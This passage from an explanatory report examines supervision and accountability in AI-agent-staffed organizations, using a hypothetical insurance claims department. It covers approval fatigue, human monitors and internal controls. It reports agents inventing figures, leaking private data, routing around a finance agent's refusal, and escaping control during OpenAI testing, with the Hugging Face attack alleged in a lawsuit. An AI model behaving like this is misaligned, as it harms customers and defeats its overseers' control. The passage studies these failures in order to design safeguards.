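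In the Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when the holes in an organization's layers of defense line up by chance. Rasmussen thinks cost pressure gradually widens the holes in every layer. If so, preventing the mistake that set off an accident might only have delayed the accident until someone made another mistake.

The model is a diagram, so a company can't use it to measure how close it is to the limit or how fast it is approaching. The model is also much easier to apply after an accident than before one. Rasmussen recommends making the limit visible and letting people practice working near it, because he expects them to use up any extra safety margin they are given.

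### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch on January 28, 1986, because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. All seven astronauts died. A presidential commission learned that NASA had kept flying despite earlier damage to the seals, and that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had objected the night before to launching in the cold. The usual explanation became that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

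The sociologist Diane Vaughan worked through NASA's records and reached a very different explanation, which she summarizes in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997). The engineers who objected that night had themselves repeatedly recommended flying with damaged seals, and the managers had followed every rule for deciding on a launch. She concluded that the disaster was "a mistake, not misconduct".

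Vaughan calls the process behind it the normalization of deviance. The engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings. When they found some, they analyzed it, reasoned that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. That decision became the precedent for the next flight, when they accepted a little more. Each decision looked routine, and the people making them didn't notice that they were steadily accepting more damage.

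The warnings were also easy to discount. After engineers fixed a problem, several flights might return without damage, which suggested the fix had worked. The worst damage so far came in January 1985, after three nights at around 20°F, but many other things had damaged the seals before and nobody expected such cold again. By mid-1985, the seals were eroding on every flight. The engineers had predicted this because a new way of positioning the seals made erosion more likely, so they took it as a sign that they understood the problem.

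Engineers needed numerical evidence to stop a launch. According to the available figures, the boosters were safe, and the schedule left no time for tests that might have produced different results. The night before the launch, the engineers worried about the cold had too little data to prove their case, and all but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the shuttle's safe returns helped make the risk look acceptable. But Challenger's last launch was only the program's 25th. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been

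0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38

so the record couldn't show that the risk was low. Nor did the disaster cure NASA of the habit. According to the publisher's summary of Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a similar decision process preceded the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

Rasmussen describes people who drift toward a limit they can't see, but NASA's engineers moved the limit themselves. They documented each change and supported it with analysis, so an auditor looking for broken rules would have found very little. The difficulty with Vaughan's account is that organizations also learn by relaxing standards that prove too strict, and some damage really is harmless. To tell whether the seal damage was harmless, NASA needed to test the seals in the cold, since more successful flights in warm weather wouldn't have helped.

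### A year in the claims department

The supervisor receives about 25 claims a day. Suppose 2% of them contain an error, or about five every two weeks. At first she spends ten minutes on each claim and catches 80% of the errors, or two a week. Nearly all the claims she approves deserve approval, so reading them carefully rarely changes her decision. After a few months she spends three minutes on each claim and catches 40% of the errors, or one a week. Her log now shows half as many errors, which makes the agents look more accurate even though they make as many mistakes as they did on her first day.

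Based on the log, the insurer raises the threshold for her review of claims from $10,000 to $15,000. After the hailstorm, families are living under tarpaulins, so the insurer lets the manager agent close roof claims of up to $25,000 without her. The exception is meant to last one weekend. Customers are grateful and nothing seems to go wrong, but nobody remembers to end the exception, and by the next storm the staff call it the storm procedure.

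The technician who maintains the review agent has relaxed its check on photographs because the supervisor looks at the large claims anyway, but the supervisor has stopped opening the photographs because the review agent checks them. At the end of the year, a manager cites the lack of complaints about overpayment as proof that the insurer's system is safe, even though overpaid customers rarely complain.

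Something similar may have happened at OpenAI when staff saw no need to act on the June alert about the agents' message board. Odd network traffic is normal at a company that regularly tests its models' hacking skills, much as eroded seals were normal at NASA. But one misjudged alert doesn't show that the staff had become less careful.

### More decisions than anyone can read

Even a supervisor who never got tired would run out of time. If each of the 600 claims involves three or four decisions by agents, the department makes about 2,000 a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take

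2,000 × 3 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

which is more than 12 people could do in an eight-hour day. One person who did nothing else would get through 160 decisions, or 8%. To look at all of them, she would have about 14 seconds for each, and she might still take the blame for whatever got past her.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 describes agents at AI companies doing work that no human reviewed. Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and argues that checking is already falling behind output.

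The supervisor could instead read a random 5% of decisions, which would take her five hours a day. If *k* decisions are wrong,

chance that the sample includes at least one = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

| Wrong decisions | Chance that a 5% sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 40 | 87% |
| 59 | 95% |

A 5% sample is good at finding frequent faults. The missing deductible, which caused 40 wrong payments an hour, had an 87% chance of turning up in the first hour's sample. A fault that affects two decisions a day would take a month of working days to reach the same chance of detection. If an agent makes a single disastrous payment, the supervisor has a 95% chance of missing it.

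A clean sample is also weak evidence that the agents made few errors. Even if they made 58 wrong decisions in a day, about one sample in 20 would contain none of them. After 20 clean days in a row, she could be fairly confident that the agents were making no more than about three errors a day, but one of those could still be very expensive.

These figures apply only if the supervisor recognizes an error when she reads it, and an invented roof area looks just like a measured one. Li and colleagues give the example of made-up references, which appeared in about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026. A reader has to search for a cited work to find out that it doesn't exist. Similarly, the supervisor would have to call the customer or find an aerial photograph to check the roof area, which takes longer than three minutes. The agents' own accounts of their work may also become less useful,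 since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules so that people can concentrate on actions that are unusual, uncertain or hard to undo. This makes better use of her five hours, but only if the claims are sorted correctly. The $5,700 claim for the ruined floor would have counted as low-risk. Keeping part of the random sample would help her find risky claims that were wrongly sorted as low-risk.

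### How approval habits change

Programmers have supervised agents for longer than most people, so the best evidence on approval habits comes from them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. From the earliest tenth of the reviews to the latest, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

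In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents' submissions probably weren't getting easier to review either, since they didn't get shorter.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than well-founded trust, because the reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. But better code would have the same effect, since reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed. The study didn't measure code quality, and the companies behind the agents updated them during the period. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a growing backlog but doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading. Even in the latest reviews, reviewers approved the code less than half the time.

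Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks its user for permission before many actions, and users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review the requests, because the quality of the requests is unknown. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

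Anthropic was making the case for an automated alternative, and the testers had less to lose than most users because they weren't working on their own projects. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that people who approved actions one at a time did much better, letting through 96 of 238 actions (40%) that went beyond the agent's task. How well people catch bad requests evidently depends heavily on the setting. The decline within a session is more worrying for the supervisor, because the supervisor's working day is one long session.

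People also widen permissions to avoid being asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Nearly all of these users had written at least one rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

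Permission rules written in advance seem to be a poor substitute for asking a person at the time. Among the first 94 participants in the experiment on permission policies, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case. Writing a good rule means foreseeing what an agent might do, which is hard even for people who can recognize a bad action when they see it.

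Oversight fails partly because approval requests tell users too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and file systems, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request had told the user too little. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the file will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns companies not to treat repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may come from fatigue or a deadline. A company that makes this mistake could widen an agent's permissions because its users are tired.

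### Whether experienced supervisors oversee better

People who approve fewer individual actions don't necessarily supervise less well. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

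This is plausible, but the numbers don't prove it. Someone who no longer receives approval requests has to interrupt to say no, so some of the interruptions may replace refusals. People who had bad experiences with the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

Better support comes from users of Claude Code, who reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent is about to do, and users see it before the work starts, when changing course is easy. The claims supervisor might likewise do more good by reading the storm procedure once a month than by skimming another hundred roof claims.

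Less frequent checking can also be justified when agents become more reliable. Li and colleagues give a formula for how many steps an agent can take between checks:

steps between checks = ln(target) / ln(reliability of each step)

Suppose the insurer wants a 90% chance that everything between two checks is correct. If each step is right 98% of the time, it needs to check every five steps. At 99.5%, it can check every 21. Someone has to measure that reliability, and the supervisor's log isn't enough because it counts only the errors she caught. Reid and colleagues recommend testing human reviewers, too, with planted errors.

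AI reviewers can help people oversee much more work. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and it did as well late in a session as early on. The testers refused only six commands that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Both missed the other 110, and AI reviewers can miss the same problems as the agents they check. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

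Adding a person to a good automated check doesn't always help. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. People sometimes miss the AI's errors and sometimes change answers that were right.

Automation can also leave people less able to help when they are needed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that it leaves operators with the hardest cases while removing the routine ones they used to practice on. Reid and colleagues suggest setting aside a share of decisions for people to make themselves. The supervisor could settle ten claims a week from the customers' original messages before looking at the agents' work. If she calls customers about their roofs and her figures keep differing from the agents', she will have found the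 figures the agents invented.

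## Who is responsible when no single agent or person decided

A supervisor who settles ten claims a week herself leaves nearly 3,000 to the agents, and people may hold her responsible for those too. It is hard to say whether they should when no single person or agent caused a mistake.

Suppose the insurer learns that it paid for a floor that had been soft since January, before the customer's policy began. A technician changes the intake agent's instructions to have it enter the earliest date the customer noticed any sign of damage. In May, another customer, whose policy began on April 1, writes that a pipe under his kitchen sink burst that morning and flooded the room. He mentions that he fixed a drip under the same sink in February. The drip had nothing to do with the burst pipe.

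The intake agent enters the February date. The assessment agent refuses the $4,200 claim because February is before the policy began. The review agent's job is to approve payments, not refusals, so the manager agent closes the claim without a further check. The claim is too small to go to the supervisor. The customer borrows money to pay the plumber.

### Four questions about one refused claim

Asking who is responsible for the refusal can mean at least four things. One is what caused it, and there are several correct answers. The insurer would have paid if the technician had worded the instruction differently, if the intake agent had treated the drip as a separate event, if the assessment agent had asked about it, or if someone had arranged for a second review of refusals.

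Fewer parties had a duty to prevent the wrong refusals. The technician should probably have tested the new instruction on some valid claims first. Whoever designed the department should have had refusals checked, since a wrong refusal hurts a customer more than a wrong payment hurts the insurer. The agents had tasks but no legal duty, because the law doesn't treat software as able to owe one.

Blame depends on people's reactions, which may be unfair. The customer will probably blame whoever signed the letter, while the insurer's managers may blame the supervisor or "the AI".

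The easiest question here is who must pay. The policy is a contract, so the insurer owes the $4,200 even if everyone was careful. Carelessness can increase the total, because in many US states an insurer that refuses a valid claim without a reasonable investigation may owe further damages.

### The bystander experiments

The 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York prompted the most famous research on neglected duties. Newspapers reported that 38 people had watched or heard the attack and that none had called the police, though later researchers have questioned that account. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the reason for the reported inaction, which commentators at the time had blamed on apathy.

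Each student sat alone in a room and discussed personal problems with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one speaker appeared to have a seizure. Some students believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four more people were listening. The intercom carried one voice at a time, so nobody could find out what the others were doing.

| Other people believed to be listening | Students who sought help before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one listener would seek help |
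|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies Darley and Latané's formula for a group of *n* independent listeners, each of whom seeks help with probability *p*:

chance that someone helps = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

By the time the voice cut out, the chance that at least one listener had gone for help was almost the same regardless of group size, because the larger number of listeners offset each one's reluctance. The victim would still have waited longer in the largest group. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, while the calculated chance that any of five listeners had done so was zero.

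The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided about whether to respond, because others shared the duty and the possible blame, and someone else might already have been helping.

Later studies mostly confirm the effect on individuals. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. Danger can weaken the effect. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which participants saw a man threaten a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large, 44% of those who were alone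 and 40% of those who had company went to help.

Bystanders help victims more often than the Genovese story suggests. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined security footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster for *Would I be Helped?*. On average, about 16 bystanders were present, and at least one intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. The likelihood that someone would intervene rose with each extra bystander.

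Copies of the same model tend to make similar decisions, so a company can't assume that if it adds more agents, one will act when the others don't.

### Whether agents leave duties to one another

Agents don't have to feel guilt or embarrassment to be compared with bystanders. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) defines diffusion of responsibility by behavior, as agents in a team failing to prevent a harm that they would prevent when working alone. Researchers can measure that without knowing why it happens. The student bystanders wanted to help but feared making fools of themselves, whereas an agent may just be following an instruction to finish its own part.

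The study repeats Shen and colleagues' sepsis and news jobs, mostly with newer Claude models. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. On the sepsis job, programs written by teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. On the news job, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points. The narrow gaps that Shen and colleagues found with Opus 4.5 therefore did not begin a steady trend.

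To look for the cause of the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the agents' logs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis job, but only 16% on the news job, where the link wasn't statistically significant. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviors, so even the 84% figure doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap.

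Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the sepsis gap. Neither did telling agents to report concerns to the manager agent. Making one coding agent the safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better. On average, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points, slightly more than the 24-point gap. On the news job, it raised the safety score by less than 2 points, against a gap of 12. Combining the lead with a written safety document added 8.5 points. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

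Two other studies are related to the bystander effect, but neither has tested it. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that simulated colleagues supported a wrong answer. With two such colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. This is closer to Asch's conformity experiments than to a bystander test, because the colleagues offered an answer instead of sharing a duty. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that some classic psychological effects appear in models only when the prompt names the experiment, and others do not appear at all. Its bystander test is still being planned.

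### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, what they could have known and whether they could have acted differently. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, because that ignores how little that person may have known or controlled. He also rejected holding the whole group responsible, because that treats an official who objected the same as one who went along.

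By that standard, the technician bears some responsibility for the untested instruction. Whoever left refusals without a check probably bears more, because that gap would let through many other mistakes, though neither of them did anything outrageous.

The comparison with government doesn't apply to the agents' part in the refusal, because demoting the intake agent would achieve nothing. People chose to give most of the steps to agents and could have chosen differently, so the people's responsibility isn't necessarily small just because agents carried out those steps.

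Sometimes a customer will suffer a loss even though everyone took reasonable care, as Perrow's theory predicts. Looking for a culprit in such cases is unfair and useless, but the customer is still short $4,200, so compensation shouldn't depend on finding one.

### Whether the supervisor is a moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The blamed person instead protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

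One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where early accounts blamed the operators who had cut back the cooling, though their instruments had misled them. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do so. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had helped create the situation.

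A rough calculation shows how much control the claims supervisor has. She reads 25 of the 600 daily claims. If errors are spread evenly and she catches 80% of those she sees, the share of the department's errors that she prevents is

(25 / 600) × 0.8 ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. Once she is catching only 40%, it is less than 2%. She had no chance at all of catching the refused claim, because nothing sent it to her. If the insurer's report on the refusal lists "inadequate supervision" as the cause, she is a moral crumple zone.

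She chose which claims the manager agent sends her, but she didn't ask for a sample of refusals. If she had the time and authority to ask for one, it is fair to hold her partly responsible for not asking. The insurer later raised her threshold to $15,000 and let the manager agent close large roof claims without her, so the insurer should answer for any mistakes those changes let through.

Elish's idea can be applied too broadly. A supervisor who approves a file without opening it has made a choice, even if the workload made it tempting. A company can also shift blame onto software by saying that its AI acted on its own.

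### What the law says in December 2026

In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterward. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, found that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

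The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerns a statement, and agents can take actions too. Older law covers one such action, forming a contract. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets automated systems form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it.

Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the rule "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still dispute that it caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to another party's fault. California law already made people generally responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care (California Legislature, 2025).

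Failures in agent-staffed organizations often come from combinations that nobody foresaw, so the foreseeability argument could matter a great deal for them. But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. An insurer could foresee that a new rule about dates would cause some wrong refusals, even though it might not foresee the February drip.

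Foreseeability is also central to California's suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, filed on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit relies on California's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

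California's claims against OpenAI are allegations. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The state is suing over OpenAI's decisions before the attack, so it doesn't need to establish what each of the 700 agents did.

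The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on deployers, the organizations that use an AI system in their work. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most such uses.

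These rules probably wouldn't cover the claims department, because the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not home insurance claims. The list does include software that assigns work to employees or evaluates them, so it could well cover an agent like Mona, which managed baristas in Stockholm. A European customer whose claim was refused might get more help from the EU's data protection law, which often lets people contest an important, fully automated decision and have a person review it.

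### Four proposed remedies

If each agent had a named human owner, the customer would have someone to ask. The experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues offer some indirect support, because giving one safety lead authority worked better than sharing the duty among everyone, although that lead was itself an agent. The strongest objection is that an owner without time or power becomes another moral crumple zone. Assigning an owner to each agent would also have missed the cause of the refused claim, because the owners of the intake and assessment agents could each show that their agent had followed its instructions. Putting one person in charge of the whole process, from the customer's letter to the decision, would work better, provided that person can change the instructions and stop the work.

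Strict liability makes a company pay for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. It suits the problem of many hands because the victim doesn't have to find out who was careless. Florida's June lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT included a strict liability claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). New EU rules extend strict product liability to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a refused claim. Even under strict liability, a company can't pay more than it has. Each of the 15 businesses that Andon Labs started in November had $1,000, and an agent can easily do more damage than that.

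Compulsory insurance would help with this, and insurers could charge careless companies more. But insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of their agents. If the losses are independent, their insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the companies run the same model and lose money only when a shared fault affects them all, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays $1 billion about one year in 100 and nothing in the others. Few insurers could survive that, so they would probably exclude such losses or limit what they pay, leaving victims of the largest failures without full cover.

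Agent identity records would show which agent acted, with whose permission and under which instructions. They are the cheapest of the four remedies and make the others easier to apply, since an insurer or a court needs to know what happened. But knowing who acted doesn't settle who should have prevented the harm. For the refused claim, the records would show that an intake agent entered February, as instructed, and that an assessment agent correctly applied the policy to that date. They would be useful mainly if they also covered people's changes to the instructions, because then the customer's lawyer could find the technician's edit and ask who had tested it.

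## Internal controls that prevent failures

If a second person had tested the technician's new instruction on a few old claims before it took effect, the insurer would probably have paid the customer with the burst pipe. A rule requiring that test would be an internal control, a procedure an organization builds into its work to prevent errors or catch them early. Companies used such controls long before they had AI agents. Before choosing controls, the insurer has to find out which of its limits nobody is enforcing.

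### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces the limits that keep a system safe. She gives the example of a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. If anything in the plant went wrong, the computer was supposed to sound an alarm and leave every control where it was. One day, a sensor signaled that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls where they were, so the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

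Every part worked as designed, but the plant had no enforced rule that the computer must open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

Leveson calls whoever or whatever enforces a limit its controller. A controller needs a goal, some way to affect the system, a model of how the system behaves, and feedback about its current state. It also needs enough time, because information and commands take a while to arrive. Even then, a limit can go unenforced if people are unsure where one controller's job ends and another's begins. At one steelworks, a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it.

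*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method based on these ideas to AI, and includes AI agents among the possible controllers. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, map who controls what, and identify how each command could become unsafe and what might cause that.

### The gaps in the claims department

In the claims department, the supervisor gives the manager agent its rules, the manager agent assigns work to the other agents, and the payment agent instructs the bank. Information moves in the opposite direction, from the customer's message and the bank's receipts through the agents to the supervisor. She gets most of her information from the manager agent's weekly report, so she relies on the agent she is supposed to control to report on its own performance.

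Several of the department's limits have no adequate controller:

| Limit | Who could enforce it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for damage that began under the policy | Assessment agent | Information, because it gets one date and not the customer's message |
| Pay at most $10,000 for one leak | Nobody | A controller that knows the total |
| Pay each claim once | Review agent | Feedback on whether the first transfer went through |
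| Refuse only claims the policy excludes | Nobody | Any check on refusals |
| Stop a fault that affects many claims | Supervisor | Time, because her report comes weekly |

The duplicate payments came from bad feedback. The payment agent had to report a transfer as failed if no receipt arrived, even though the transfer might have gone through. Leveson describes a similar flaw in several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, where the control panel showed that power had reached a valve and the operators assumed the valve had moved. The insurer's software could check a transfer's status with the bank before anyone repeats it.

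### When one organization governs every agent

The framework that Reid and colleagues wrote for Australia's AI Safety Institute in August 2026 sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. An insurer that runs all six agents can apply every control on its own authority. Where several companies' agents meet under agreed rules, as in an online marketplace, each company controls only its own agents. On the open internet, there may be no shared rules. A customer may have a personal AI agent file the claim, which would take the insurer out of the first category without the insurer deciding to leave it.

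Within each category, the framework links conditions that make failure more likely, such as free-text handoffs, to particular failures and possible controls. Some controls prevent a failure, and others limit the damage. Both kinds depend on basics such as agent identities and logs, and someone has to test whether the controls work. Reid and colleagues don't prescribe a set of controls, since a failure trivial in one business may be disastrous in another. This is sensible, but it leaves the insurer to decide which controls are worth their cost.

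The insurer can also ask whether a task needs an agent. Subtracting a deductible, for example, does not need one. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) ranks backups and added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. It favors removing the hazard, simplifying the design, or adding interlocks, which block a dangerous combination of actions. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

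### Structured handoffs

A structured handoff is a form with fixed fields that software checks before the next agent starts, so an omission stops the work. Reid and colleagues give an example of what can happen without one. A booking agent receives a travel request without a departure airport or seat class, assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from the head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

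Someone has to design the form, and every question to a customer adds a delay. A form can also be complete but wrong, as it was for the ruined floor. The insurer could use separate fields for the day the customer found the damage and the day of its first sign, and add a field for the source of each figure. But it can't foresee every field it will need, and in the discount experiment a form with more approval fields didn't help. Attaching the customer's original message to the form is an easy precaution.

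### Permissions tied to the original requester

An agent with wide access may do something for a person who isn't authorized to do it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Organizations can prevent it by making each request carry the permissions of the person who started it, so that those permissions don't grow as the request passes from agent to agent.

Ma and colleagues tested a repair for the workflow in which specialists disclosed private details. Each request now had to include the employee's identity, the subject of the question, the question, and a list of the fields the employee was allowed to see. Software supplied the identity and took the list from company policy, so the agents couldn't make them up. It also rejected any request with missing or extra fields. In one run, the assistant sent three requests without the required fields. The software rejected all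 three, even when the assistant wrote the employee's identity into the question. The assistant then used the public directory to answer that the budget allocation was pending and to name the project's owner.

That answer was safe but less useful than a properly authorized one. The company also has to keep the list of permissions current. Part of the repair still depended on the specialist following instructions, because it could retrieve the full record and was only told to leave out the rest. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models disclosed private information in roughly 40% of summaries of group meetings despite explicit privacy instructions. A stricter design gives the agents placeholders, and trusted software fills in the real values only if the recipient is allowed to see them.

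### Spending limits in ordinary software

Ma and colleagues moved the rule for the shared compensation cap into the payment software. The software adds up what a customer has received from all agents in the quarter and refuses any payment that would exceed the cap, so no agent has to look up the rule in the handbook. It must check the total and record the payment in one step. Otherwise, two payments made at the same moment could both be approved even if together they exceed the cap.

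The insurer's limit of $10,000 per leak is harder to enforce this way, because the two claim numbers don't show that the damage to the kitchen floor and the ceiling below it came from the same leak. An agent or a person has to link the claims, and if they fail to do so correctly, the software may not enforce the limit.

Even a perfectly enforced cap limits only the total. In some of the repaired runs, the finance agent rejected a payment, and another agent then made it under its own authority to approve small amounts. The software allowed the payment because the customer's total stayed below the cap.

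Strict limits also create pressure for exceptions. A family whose house is uninhabitable may deserve an early payment that the rule forbids, so someone needs the authority to override it. The exceptions can become routine, as with the storm procedure. The space shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, though some had a backup. According to Dulac and colleagues, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time that allowed the shuttle to fly despite unresolved problems with these components.

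### Separation of duties

Auditors have long insisted that no single party may both start and approve a sensitive action. COSO, a US body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, says this separation of duties remains necessary with AI. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies the 17 principles of its general internal control framework, last revised in 2013, to AI, including agents that carry out multi-step tasks. COSO also wants every AI tool to have a named owner with the authority to change it, and companies to treat AI output as a claim that needs validation.

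The insurer already separates duties to some extent. The payment agent prepares each transfer and the review agent approves it, so the payment agent can't send money on its own. This protects the insurer much less if the review agent has no basis for its approval. In one of Ma and colleagues' contract runs, the generalist returned no substantive review but still recommended signing, and the next summary described the contract as reviewed with no open risks. After the repair, software blocked signing unless there was evidence that a legal review had covered that contract and every important topic in it.

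Changes to instructions need two parties as well. COSO counts prompts among the settings that companies should control as strictly as any other critical system setting. The technician could still write the new date instruction, but a colleague would run it on 200 settled claims and look at every decision that changed. If one claim in 100 mentions an earlier, unrelated problem such as the February drip, the chance that the test includes at least one is

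1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The test might take an afternoon, but it would miss rarer cases and would not protect against a supplier updating the model overnight. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes more broadly that safeguards always match the capabilities and autonomy of the model in use, so a new model should trigger the same test as a new instruction.

### Checks against the original task

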